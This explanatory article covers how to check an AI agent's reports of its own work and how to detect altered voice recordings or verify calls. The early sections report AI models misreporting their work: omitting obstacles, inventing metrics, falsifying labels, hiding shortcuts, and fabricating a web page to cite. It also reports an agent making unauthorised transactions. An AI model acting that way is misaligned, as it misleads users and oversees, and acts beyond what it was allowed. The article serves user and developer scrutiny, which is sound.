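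OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's assessment that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Such an omission can mislead Bob even if everything in the report is true. For example, his agent might report that it "sent the gym a cancellation request" and leave out that the gym accepts cancellations only by post.

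### Three explanations for a false report

The model may invent work without intending to deceive, by filling a gap with likely text, as Whisper did when nobody was speaking. In its safety report on o3, OpenAI observed that the model made more claims overall than its predecessor o1, and so made more correct claims and more invented ones. Transluce suggested that o3 also invented accounts of its work because OpenAI's software removed its earlier reasoning from the conversation, so it had no record of how it had found an answer when a user asked.

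Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps sometimes support this explanation. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes older AI agents that promoted their projects by email and made up user numbers and testimonials from teachers. The written reasoning behind one set of inventions contained only a note to include "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", with no plan to deceive anyone and no sign that the model had noticed it lacked such figures. The Replit agent's statement about the backups also fits invention better than a cover-up, because it made the agent's mistake look worse than it was.

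*Training that rewards a convincing report.* During training, a grader scores the model's work, and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a report of success that it believes, takes away 1 point for a false report that it catches, and gives 0 for an honest "I couldn't do it". If the grader catches a share *c* of false reports, a false report earns on average

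(1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c*

False reports earn more than honest ones whenever the grader catches fewer than half of them. With a penalty of 9 points, they would earn more only if the grader caught fewer than one in ten. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a model could learn to misreport without anyone wanting it to.

A developer could test this explanation by changing only the scoring and checking whether false reports become rarer. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether it is correct, because OpenAI changed the training data as well as the grading. OpenAI seems to take the explanation seriously, since after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra it planned to look for the root cause and to reward the correct behaviour in training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

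In deliberate concealment, a model's reasoning acknowledges a failure that its report hides. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, tasks beyond its abilities and often found intentional deception in its written reasoning. Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar mismatch in GPT-5.6 Sol, which frequently played down or omitted its shortcuts in summaries for the user while calling them cheating in its reasoning. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote notes to itself about hiding errors from the user, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*.

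In Apollo's labelling test, GPT-6 Astra usually falsified labels in 0.17% of runs. When the instructions explained the harm that wrong labels would do, it falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the usual rate. The model could evidently do the work honestly, so inability is a poor explanation for the false labels in the other runs.

Training and concealment can both explain the same case, because a model may learn to conceal failures if concealment scores well in training. Each of the three explanations has good evidence in at least some cases, so no single one seems likely to cover them all. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

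### Asking the agent what went wrong

Bob can ask his agent to list everything it failed to do or could not confirm. This takes little effort and may help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested ways to make models more honest, and prompts that encourage honesty were among the best it found.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a report after its main answer. OpenAI scored this report only for honesty and did not penalize the model for admitting faults in it. According to Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior*, the average probability of a confession was 74.3%. Such reports are useful to a developer looking for faults, but an empty list of problems would not prove to Bob that his membership is cancelled.

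### The gym's own confirmation

Bob can check whether he is still a member by logging in to his account on the gym's website or phoning the front desk. He should type in the website's address himself, because an agent can create the page it offers as evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an unreleased agent that had to name lakes larger than five square kilometres and cite a web page. The agent found the right answers but no page it could cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that.

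A link, a screenshot or a pasted confirmation number from the agent is therefore only as reliable as the agent. An email that arrives directly from the gym is better evidence, but if the agent manages the mailbox, Bob can't conclude much from a missing email, because the agent may have archived or deleted it.

A genuine receipt can still record the wrong action. The gym may have cancelled the membership from next year instead of next month, so Bob needs to check the date as well as the word "cancelled". Many tasks produce no receipt. If the agent reports that it compared ten gyms and picked the cheapest, no outside party knows how many it looked at, or whether it favoured a sponsor as the e-book chatbot did.

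### Records that the agent cannot edit

Bob's accounts keep their own records, such as his bank's list of payments, a shop's order history and his sent email folder. He can open these without the agent and compare them with its report. If the agent says it emailed the gym but the email isn't in the sent folder, he has a good reason to investigate.

These records can also reveal actions that the agent left out of its report. In OpenAI's deliberately tricky workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, even under the default rules on when to ask the user. Bob would find a purchase made elsewhere on his bank statement, not in the gym's confirmation.

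The check fails if the agent can change the record. An agent with full access to a mailbox can delete a sent message, whereas it normally can't remove a payment from the bank's list. If the email service allows it, Bob can improve the check in advance by letting the agent read and write emails but not delete them.

Some agents also keep a log of their steps. The log is more reliable than the agent's summary if ordinary software records each command as it runs, but it is of little use if the model writes it. Even a reliable log can show only that the agent opened a contract, not whether it took account of the notice period on page four.

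Technical logs are even harder to use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* criticises OpenAI's advice that users should supervise the agent's work, because people without programming knowledge probably won't notice a mistake until it has done damage. It also points out that people buy capable agents to avoid supervising them. Both objections apply less to a bank statement, which Bob can read in a minute, than to someone like Lemkin, to whom they apply fully because he was using an agent to build software he had not written himself.

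### A task with a known answer

Users can check work that leaves no outside record by including a few items whose answers they already know. Suppose Bob asks his agent to check forty invoices for errors, and it checks twelve but reports that it checked all forty. If Bob has put an obvious mistake in one of them, there is a 70% chance (28 in 40) that the agent skipped that invoice, and its failure to mention the mistake would show Bob that the report is false.

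Three planted mistakes work much better. If the agent picks its twelve invoices at random, the chance that all three are among them is

(12 × 11 × 10) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 2.2%

so Bob would catch the agent about 98% of the time. An agent is more likely to start at the top and stop early, so he should put at least one mistake near the end. He should work on copies and keep a list of his changes, or he may end up paying an invoice that he falsified himself.

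The method often misses small omissions. If the agent skips two of the forty invoices, three planted mistakes will expose it only 15% of the time. A missed mistake also doesn't prove that the agent skipped the invoice, since it may have read the page and overlooked the error. Bob would have reason to distrust the report in either case, but the agent's claim to have checked all forty would be false only if it had skipped one. If the planted mistakes are too obvious, a capable model may recognise them as a test and work more carefully than usual.

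## Hearing the change or detecting it with software

Bob could plant mistakes in the invoices because he knew their original contents. When Alice sends him a voice message, he usually has no original to compare it with, so he has to listen for changes or use software to detect them. People are fairly bad at hearing such changes. Software can be very good at detecting them, mostly when it has been trained on the same kind of alteration, but it often misses edits as short as a changed digit or a missing "not".

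### Telling a clone from a real voice

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 voices with a commercial service and tested them on 604 people. About half of these people judged whether two clips were of the same person, without being told that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was a clone of the voice in the other, they judged the speakers to be the same about 80% of the time. They rarely made this mistake with two real people who sounded alike, so they weren't simply answering "same" every time.

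The other participants heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips, which suggests that a single changed word would be hard to hear.

The largest study so far suggests that people have become more suspicious without becoming better at spotting fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game, and compared them with results from a similar game in 2021. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in 2021, but correctly identified only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Part of this drop may come from a change in the recordings, since two of the three collections that supplied the real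 speech appeared after 2021.

Players' accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, and then stopped improving. Practice may explain only part of this gain, because most people soon quit and the better players may have stayed longer.

Scam calls could be even harder to judge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged 16 short clips of fraudulent calls, half of them recorded by humans, and got only 37.5% right. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "um" and "uh" into the scripts for both humans and machines. The exact figure means little with so few people and clips, but the study does show that hesitation is no longer good evidence of a human speaker.

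In most of these experiments, listeners did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well, such as a partner or close friend. Familiarity with Alice's voice could help Bob detect an impostor, but could help less against software that leaves most of her real voice in place.

### Changed words in a real recording

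Alali and Theodorakopoulos (2025), in *Partial Fake Speech Attacks in the Real World Using Deepfake Audio*, asked 148 people to tell partly fake speech from real speech. They were right 16% of the time for unknown voices and 17.5% for known ones. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so most listeners probably believed the altered clips rather than being unsure about them.

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts that sounded artificial in 20 clips, which they could replay as often as they liked. In the partly synthetic clips, they marked 29.3% of the synthetic speech and wrongly marked 11.4% of the real speech. They marked only 8.3% of the speech in the fully synthetic clips, perhaps because those contained no real voice for comparison. On average, they reported 71.5% confidence.

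The same listeners gave the synthetic clips lower ratings for qualities such as clarity and expressiveness. They apparently noticed a difference but did not conclude that the speech was fake. An uneasy feeling about a message may therefore be worth acting on, though a bad microphone can also cause it. The listeners also knew they were looking for fakes, unlike someone taking a call at work.

People with cochlear implants have fewer clues for spotting fake speech. An implant turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve through a limited number of channels. It prioritises the frequencies that matter most for understanding words and loses some finer detail, such as changes in pitch. The University of Florida's *Audio Deepfake study could help cochlear implant users* reports that 87 people with good hearing identified fakes with 78% accuracy, compared with 67% for 35 implant users.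 The implant users were twice as likely to mistake a fake for real speech.

Implant users had the most trouble with voice conversion, which keeps much of the natural rhythm of the original speech. The implant removes some of the detail that might reveal the conversion. Kevin Butler, who led the research, suggests that future hearing devices could warn their users. This would require software that can detect details the user can't hear.

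### One score for the whole recording

A software detector is usually a neural network trained on many real and fake recordings. In their survey of partially edited audio, Zhang and colleagues distinguish *detection*, which assesses whether a recording has been edited, from *localisation*, which finds the edited parts. Localisation would be more useful to Bob. If it flagged the account number, he would know what to confirm, whereas a general warning about a two-minute message would leave him doubting all of it.

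A detector that judges a recording as a whole can also miss a short edit because the real speech outweighs it. Suppose a detector scores every moment from 0 for real to 1 for fake, then averages the scores. If one fake word makes up 2.8% of a recording, even perfect scores would average only 0.028. Real detectors combine their evidence in more complex ways, but they can have the same problem.

The 2.8% figure comes from MIST, a collection of altered recordings that *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced to test this problem. The researchers replaced one, two or three words at a time in 217,880 real recordings in six languages, producing 496,989 altered versions. A replaced word lasted about a quarter of a second on average. Detectors trained on fully synthetic speech gave these recordings near-zero scores for being fake.

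The company Neural Defend reports a similar weakness in its own product. For *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), it tested its detector on sentences in which editing software had replaced one word:

| Share of the clip that was fake | Share of altered clips detected |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2.4% |
| 10–25% | 24.6% |
| 25–50% | 62.6% |
| 50% or more | 92.8% |

A changed word lasting a third of a second would take up about 1% of a 30-second voice message, so the top row is the relevant one for Bob. The detector was also usually far from flagging the altered clips it missed. It scored 77% of them below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means fake, so a low score is not much reassurance that no single word was changed.

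The test sentences came from *PartialEdit* (2025), which generated only the new word and pasted it back into the original recording. *PartialEdit* also includes a second version of each sentence, in which the whole recording passed through the editing program's compression. Neural Defend's detector caught 100% of these compressed versions, compared with 31.0% and 36.6% of the pasted edits from the two editing programs. The changed words were the same, so the detector was evidently reacting to the compression. The test included no unedited recordings, so it doesn't show how often the detector would flag one that had passed through the same compression.

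### The joins around a new word

The oldest way to change a recording is to cut out a word and paste in another, which tends to leave traces at the joins. The background noise may jump, the echo of the room may change, or the faint hum of the mains electricity may not line up across the join. Pasting in a synthetic word still leaves joins.

With newer editing models, the software removes a word and gives the model the sound before and after the gap, along with the new text. The model then generates speech that matches the speaker's rhythm and the room noise on both sides. This may leave no abrupt change to find, so a detector trained to detect one will do worse.

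*Detecting the Undetectable* (Huang, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. Its 17 listeners found the filled gaps harder to spot than the pasted words, but a detector trained on filled gaps still found them reliably. The researchers also put real recordings through the same conversion to check that the detector wasn't just recognising processed sound, as Neural Defend's seems to have done. It could still tell the edited recordings from the real ones. Loud background noise made it much worse at locating the edit, although it could usually still tell that there was one.

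Another drawback of looking for joins is that honest recordings have them too. A radio editor who cuts out a cough leaves a join between two pieces of real speech. Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, made similar harmless edits by inserting 0.4 seconds of a speaker's real voice into another real recording of the same person. Their detector's false positive rate was 2.89% for unedited speech and 25.63% for the harmless edits.

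Training on more examples of such edits lowered the 25.63% to 5.48%, but the share of synthetic speech that the detector missed rose from 8.98% to 22.31%. At a stricter setting that flagged less real speech, the detector missed about a third of the synthetic speech with or without the extra training.

### When the word is gone

The nurse's missing "not" is especially hard to detect because a deleted word, unlike a replaced one, leaves no audio to check for signs of synthesis. Xue, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Speech Editing Detection and Content Localization via Prior-Enhanced Audio LLMs* that software searching each moment for something odd has no direct evidence of the missing content. At best, it can find traces around where the word was.

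*Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization* (Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues, 2026) tested software trained to locate edits made by two programs, VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech, on 53,727 recordings from the same programs. The better version of the software had an *equal error rate* of 0.75% with VoiceCraft and 3.78% with SSR-Speech. This is the error rate when the software is set so that the share of edited moments it misses equals the share of real moments it wrongly flags.

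These are good results. The software classified stretches of 0.16 seconds, so an error rate of 3.78% means it would get about two of the roughly 62 stretches in a ten-second recording wrong. Many of the errors may well be right next to the edited word, where they would do little harm.

For deletions, the researchers also report a score that reaches 100% only if the detector marks all the edited moments and no others. The detector scored 96.42% on VoiceCraft's deletions but 79.15% on SSR-Speech's, where a second version scored 75.44%. The researchers don't know why the scores for the two editing programs differ so much. Bob therefore can't learn much from a detector's average score about whether it would catch a missing "not", particularly when he doesn't know which program might have removed it.

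### Software that learns the wrong habit

Fursule and colleagues' software was trained on both editing programs. Software without that advantage can do much worse. Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Localize Fake Words in Partially Fake Speech?*, gave a language model the sound and transcript of each recording and had it mark the fake words. On a measure where 100% means that it marked exactly the right words, the model scored 97.51% on recordings from the collection it had trained on but 0.09% on a different collection, because it labeled nearly every word there as real.

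A version that received only the transcripts still scored about 84% on familiar data, because ChatGPT had chosen the changes in both collections. Instructed to alter the meaning, ChatGPT had often replaced positive words with negative ones, so the model learned to associate words like "terrible" and "hate" with tampering. It might therefore flag a genuine recording of someone describing a terrible holiday, and it would have no basis for detecting a changed account number.

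The researchers think this habit may explain the collapse on unfamiliar recordings. It can't be the whole explanation, since both collections had the same habit. A buyer should ask whether a detector's advertised accuracy was measured on edits made by programs that weren't in its training data. Müller and Choong warn that detectors perform poorly on new kinds of synthetic voice, even though their own was right 94.5% of the time in their listening game, far more often than the players.

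### Harmless changes that look the same

Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would give the wrong answer to many users who want to know whether they are being deceived. Suppose a noise remover on Alice's phone rebuilds her speech and gets every word right. The detector would correctly flag the speech as machine-made, but Bob, who is listening, would have no reason to worry. The same is true of a disclosed correction or an agreed translation.

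Detectors can also miss forgeries. The spoken codes that Shirvanian and Saxena forged, for example, contained only the speaker's real voice. If developers train a detector to ignore harmless joins between pieces of real speech, it may also ignore forgeries like these. An old message replayed as new has no joins to detect.

Better software won't solve this problem because the sound doesn't show who knew about an edit or agreed to it, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey. A detector can at most find that something has processed this part of the recording. Bob still has to find out what processed it and who knew.

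Ordinary processing can also cause false alarms. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) tested evening out a recording's volume, which makes loud sounds quieter and brings up the background noise. Detectors then flagged 8.38% to 11.93% of the real speech as fake. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) warns that noise and telephone lines can increase both false alarms and missed fakes.

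Processing can also help detection. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that cleaning up poor recordings with Adobe's speech enhancement tool made detectors more accurate. The effect depends on the processing and the detector, so a user can't assume that a noise remover caused a detector to flag a recording as fake.

### Warnings during a call

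Some phones already check calls as they happen. GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection*, a case study from the mobile operators' trade association, describes an app from the South Korean operator LG Uplus. The app transcribes the conversation, and a small language model checks whether it resembles a scam. The model was trained on real fraud cases from the police and the national forensic service, with personal details removed. The app also checks for synthetic voices. If either check finds something, the phone shows a warning and plays a sound. All of this runs on the phone, so the audio doesn't go to a server.

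LG Uplus reports an accuracy of 95% and about 5,500 detections a month. The case study doesn't specify whether the 95% applies to scam conversations, synthetic voices or both, and it doesn't give the false positive rate or describe the test calls. If 95% of those calls were harmless, an app that never gave a warning would also be 95% accurate. We also don't know how many of the 5,500 detections were real fraud.

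The app's design suits the calls it targets, in which a criminal talks for several minutes about a frozen account or a kidnapped child. If software changed only the account number in Alice's call, neither part of the app would have much to detect.

### One million calls

Suppose a phone company checks one million calls, of which 100 have been altered. Its detector catches 95% of the altered calls and wrongly flags 1% of the unaltered ones.

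| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered calls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Unaltered calls | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct, which means roughly 105 false alarms for every correct one. The detector performs as its maker promised, but unaltered calls are so common that 1% of them far outnumbers all the altered ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one unaltered call in 10,500.

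The alarm still raises the chance that Bob's call was altered from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. That is high enough to justify checking the call but not accusing anyone.

The right response also depends on the kind of call. Suppose one in a hundred calls in which someone gives new payment details is altered. This rate is probably far too high, but it shows the effect. A million such calls would include 10,000 altered ones, and the same detector would give 9,500 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms would now be correct.

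The assumed 95% detection rate is high for short edits. Neural Defend's detector caught only 2.4% of fakes when less than a tenth of the clip was fake. At that rate, the absence of an alarm would lower the chance that a call with new payment details had been altered only from 1% to 0.99%.

### What to do with an alarm

If an alarm sounds while Alice is giving Bob her account number, he should hold off on the payment and confirm the number outside the call. Questions that test her identity won't show whether the number was altered. It makes sense to tell her about the alarm in a neutral way, since the problem may be in her phone. If nothing in the call would lead him to pay, sign, travel or take a medicine, he can reasonably ignore the alarm.

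With a recording, Bob has more time. If the software marks a passage, he should play it and ask Alice what she said there. Messaging apps often compress the files they forward, so he can also ask her for the original and run the check again on that. If the alarm disappears, compression was a likely cause. Someone may also have altered the recording after it left her phone, so he should compare the words in the two versions.

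A second detector from another company is worth trying, but its result isn't independent confirmation, because both detectors may have trained on the same datasets and make the same mistakes. A watermark in the audio would be better evidence of synthetic speech, if the software that generated the speech added one.

Bob should confirm a new account number even when the detector gives no warning. The detector is most useful to him on calls and messages he would otherwise have trusted without checking, because even a warning that is usually wrong may prompt him to make a one-minute check.

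## Verifying a phone call

A detector judges a call by its sound, so it becomes less useful as fake voices improve. Other methods require the caller, or the caller's phone, to prove something, such as possession of a secret key. These can work even against a perfect voice clone, but most of them check only who is calling. If software changes the account number that Alice reads to Bob, an identity check will still pass because the caller is Alice.

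The phone number on the screen is weak evidence of who is calling, because criminals can make a call appear to come from a number that isn't theirs. US phone companies have to sign internet-based calls with one of three grades, which show how confident they are that the caller has the right to use the number. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 25% of calls with the middle grade and 33% of those with the lowest were robocalls. The signature can also be lost when a call passes through an older network.

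### A silent confirmation from the contact's phone

*How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes fake call detection, which Google began adding to Android phones in June 2026. Suppose Bob's phone rings and shows the name of Alice, one of his contacts. If she is really calling, her phone also silently sends his an encrypted confirmation over RCS, a standard that many phones now use in place of ordinary text messages. If no confirmation arrives, Bob's phone queries Alice's. If her phone replies that it isn't making a call, Bob sees a warning that someone may be pretending to call from her number, with advice to hang up.

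A criminal who has copied Alice's voice and number can't make her phone send the confirmation. The feature doesn't analyse the voice, so better cloning won't defeat it. It is on by default, and Bob doesn't have to do anything unless he sees the warning.

Both people need Android 12 or later, Google's phone and contacts apps, and Google Messages with RCS. Calls between an Android phone and an iPhone are therefore not currently checked, although Google says other companies can build the feature into their apps. Calls from office landlines are not checked either. Help Net Security's *New Android feature promises to spot deepfake scam calls* points out that criminals increasingly use cloned voices against businesses, where a fake call from the boss may seem to come from a desk phone.

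If Bob sees no warning, he can't conclude that the call is genuine. Google describes a warning only for cases in which Alice's phone replies that it isn't calling, and doesn't explain what happens if her phone is off or has no connection. A criminal can also avoid the check by calling from an unknown number and claiming that Alice has lost her phone. Nothing would then prompt Bob's phone to query hers, because the caller isn't using her number.

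The feature checks only which device is calling, so a thief with Alice's unlocked phone would pass. Alice would also pass if software on the line were changing her words. Because the feature checks only incoming calls, it wouldn't stop FakeCall from redirecting a call the user makes to their bank. FakeCall also replaces the default phone app, and the feature works only when Google's phone app is the default.

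### A secret key hidden in the speech

CallShield, a research system that Rabhi and colleagues built in Qatar, sends its messages inside the sound of the call, so it needs no internet connection. Two callers, Alice and Bob, first have to share a secret key, for example when they meet. During a call, Alice's phone cuts her speech into 40-millisecond frames and hides one bit in each frame as a watermark, so the phones can exchange 25 bits a second.

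Alice's phone sends a short start signal. Bob's phone replies with a *challenge*, 128 bits generated for this call. Alice's phone combines the challenge with the secret key to calculate a 128-bit response, and Bob's phone does the same calculation and compares the results. If they match, Bob's phone sends a final signal to confirm. A criminal who has recorded an earlier call can't reuse the old response, because the new call has a new challenge.

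The exchange is slow because phone lines damage some of the bits. To allow for this, CallShield expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits, which lets the receiving phone repair up to 55 errors. One message then takes

511 ÷ 25 ≈ 20 seconds

and the challenge and response together take about 41. With the shorter signals and some waiting time, a run without errors took 54.8 seconds. When the researchers allowed up to three attempts, the average was 63 seconds. Bob would have to put off any decision for the first minute of the call, when a criminal would probably press him hardest.

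On clean audio, 86% of genuine callers passed on the first attempt and 99.2% passed within three. Over 95% passed when the researchers added noise, echo or other common disturbances. No caller without the key passed. These results come from recorded conversations on a simulated line. A real call may also go through a noise remover that rebuilds the speech and erases the watermark.

With a pass rate of 99.2%, about one genuine call in 125 fails the check, and on a poor line it could be one in 20. For most people, impostor calls are far rarer than that, so if a call fails, Bob should call Alice back rather than accuse her.

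Rabhi and colleagues assume that the criminal can't take over a call in progress or control the phone company's equipment. This assumption is important because the response depends only on the key and the challenge, not on what Alice says. Without it, an intruder on the line could let the exchange finish and then change the account number she gives from 123456 to 704815.

### Tasks that a voice converter handles badly

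Google's feature and CallShield both require Alice to prepare in advance. Some researchers have instead tried to expose a fake voice by asking the caller to do something unusual. This works only against a criminal who speaks through a live voice converter. A converter trained on ordinary speech may fail when the criminal whispers or talks over music.

Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) introduced task-based checks for audio calls in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*. Their system, D-CAPTCHA, is named after the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. It gives the caller a task, checks the response for distortion and confirms that the caller did the task. It also compares the voice before and during the task, so a criminal can't pass by briefly switching off the voice converter. It was right 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 71% for detection without a task.

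Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tried 20 tasks in *PITCH*. They recorded 100 people, converted the recordings into one another's voices to make 1.6 million fakes, and kept the ten tasks that worked best. They then removed the fakes that were easy to spot and tested people and software on a smaller set, half real and half fake.

| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
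| People who could change their answer after seeing the software's verdict | 79.4% |
| People, with the software overruling them when it was more confident | 84.5% |
| Software alone | 87.7% |

The software was most accurate on its own, so the combined method gave up some accuracy to keep people in control of 56% of the decisions. The researchers accept this loss because a wrongly rejected call can't be recovered, unlike an email in a spam folder. People who were wrong switched to the software's correct verdict 45.4% of the time, while its wrong verdict misled people who were right 29.8% of the time.

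Listeners' accuracy depended heavily on the choice of task. Without any task, they were right 52.2% of the time, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 84.9% when the caller spoke with a hand cupped over the mouth and to 89.2% when instrumental music was playing, but only to 58.8% when the caller kept the mouth still.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because by 2024 six of D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks no longer worked against a newer converter. Mittal and colleagues still argue that some task will always defeat such software, because it doesn't simulate the human throat and mouth. That seems too confident, since they trace one of the converter's failures, on high-pitched speech, to a shortage of such voices in the training data, which a developer can fix by adding more.

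Voice converters have improved since then. *Conan* (Zhang, Tian and Duan, July 2025) said live models still struggled to preserve the words, sound natural and imitate voices they had not been trained on. A year later, *Zero-VC* needed only 63 milliseconds of computing on a server processor for each second of speech, and listeners found its output closer to the target voice than the output of several slower systems that don't work live. *StyleStream 2.0* (2026) converts speaking style live and lets the user control it, so asking a caller to sound happy or sad may no longer hinder an impostor much.

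No one seems to have published a test of the PITCH tasks against these newer models, and the original study didn't include commercial products such as ElevenLabs. Bob can still ask a suspicious caller to whisper a sentence. A burst of garbled sound would be a good reason to hang up, but a clear whisper should not reassure him much.

Real callers can fail these tasks too. When the researchers asked people to speak while holding their noses, reviewers judged that only 43% of the recordings met the request. A hoarse voice or a speech impediment could also raise unfair suspicion. The task can't expose software that changes only the account number, because the real Alice whispers in her own voice.

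### Codes that both people read aloud

ZRTP, the system behind the short codes in some encrypted calling apps, addresses the different problem of an intruder between the two phones. The phones agree on a new encryption key for each call, and the codes depend on that key. An intruder would have to agree on a separate key with each phone, so the two phones would show different codes.

If there was no intruder when the phones agreed on the key, the encryption also protects the words from being changed in transit. Each packet of sound carries a check code that depends on its contents and on a key that only the two phones have. If someone in the network changes a packet, for example to alter a spoken account number, the receiving phone rejects it.

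The weak point is the step where users compare the code aloud. Zimmermann argued in 2011 that an intruder would struggle to forge a spoken code, because the intruder couldn't know when the users would read it out or which of them would speak. Some apps show words instead of digits, and users can work these into the conversation unpredictably. Shirvanian and Saxena weakened this argument by forging codes, and language models have weakened it further.

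Users can avoid much of this problem by comparing the codes once in person. The phones save a secret from each call and use it in the next. If Alice and Bob make their first call at the same table, they can check that the codes on both screens match, and an intruder who was absent from that call can't join a later one unnoticed. Someone who steals the saved secret can use it only in the next call, because the phones replace it every time.

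When the saved secrets don't match, the app has to warn the user. This may mean there is an intruder, or only that Alice has a new phone. Bob should then compare codes with her again, preferably in person or over a video call from other devices, because a code read aloud on the suspect call could be forged.

Matching codes don't identify the person at the other end. If a stranger with Alice's cloned voice calls Bob directly, the codes match because there is no intruder between the two phones. The missing saved secret might expose the stranger, who could easily explain it by claiming to have just bought a new phone.

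The apps can also have faults. *Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (2017) examined the most common apps that used ZRTP and found a serious flaw that let someone listen in even when the users had compared the codes correctly.

### Comparing the speech at both ends

Ordinary phone calls can't use the same kind of packet check, because phone networks recompress the sound along the way. A normal hash would change every time, even if nobody had altered the words. *AuthentiCall* (Reaves, Blue and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses speech fingerprints, which are short codes that change only a little when the network compresses the speech but a great deal when the words are different.

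AuthentiCall carries the voice over an ordinary phone call and verifies the call over a separate data connection. Each user first proves control of a phone number and receives a digital certificate for it. When someone calls, the two phones check each other's certificates before the recipient answers, which adds at most 1.4 seconds. During the call, both phones calculate fingerprints of the speech and compare them over the data connection.

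A fingerprint has 512 bits for each second of speech. Normal network processing changes roughly 50 to 100 of them (10% to 20%). If someone substitutes different speech, about 246 bits (48%) change on average, close to the 256 expected for two unrelated fingerprints. The gap between 100 and 246 leaves room for a threshold that rarely flags genuine speech or misses a substitution.

Reaves and colleagues report that AuthentiCall detected 99% of the altered audio, and that a typical user would see a false alarm about once in six years. These results are far better than those of synthetic speech detectors, which have to work without the original audio. AuthentiCall compares what Bob's phone received with what Alice's phone sent, so it doesn't have to recognize the sound of a fake voice.

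One changed digit may last only a third of a second, so the fingerprint for that second would still come mostly from real speech and might change by fewer than 246 bits. Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested shorter edits in *BVI*, a University of Queensland design that builds on AuthentiCall's method. BVI detected every splice, even when only 2% of the audio was new, at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. But they used artificial speech that had never been through a real phone network, and they present the results as an upper limit.

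BVI is meant for calls from organisations such as banks. For each call, the bank's phone system has to prove that it holds a valid credential from a registered organisation. In Australia, text messages from unregistered sender names have been labelled "Unverified" since July 2026, but voice calls have no equivalent. Pothapala and colleagues also list ten kinds of attack and the methods that cover them. Only comparing fingerprints covers attacks in which someone replaces the sound after the caller has proved who they are. Checking the calling number or detecting synthetic speech is not enough.

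AuthentiCall has been public for nine years, but no consumer product seems to compare speech in this way. Both people would have to install the same system, and Google's feature shows how much that requirement limits coverage, even when the software is already on most Android phones.

### When one of the phones changes the words

Reaves and colleagues assume that the software on both phones is intact. Suppose instead that malicious software controls Alice's phone. She says 123456, and the software changes this to 704815 before calculating the fingerprint. Bob's phone receives 704815 and the fingerprint calculated from it, and reports that the two match.

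Malicious software on Bob's phone can defeat the check even more easily. It can let the phone compare the genuine speech with the genuine fingerprint, then change the number before Bob hears it. If it controls the screen, it can skip the comparison and display a tick.

The comparison could still reveal some changes inside a phone, but only those made between the points where the two phones calculate their fingerprints. If Alice's phone calculates its fingerprint close to the microphone and a faulty app changes her words later, the fingerprints will no longer match. They will still match if the driver changes her words before her phone calculates the fingerprint.

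| Method | A stranger calls with a cloned voice | An intruder in the network changes words | Software on one of the phones changes words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's fake call detection | Reveals it if the stranger fakes a contact's number and both people use Google's apps | No | No |
| CallShield | Reveals that the stranger has no key | No | No |
| Unusual tasks | Sometimes, with older live converters | No | No |
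| ZRTP codes | Only if the app notices a missing saved secret | Yes, if nobody forges the comparison | No |
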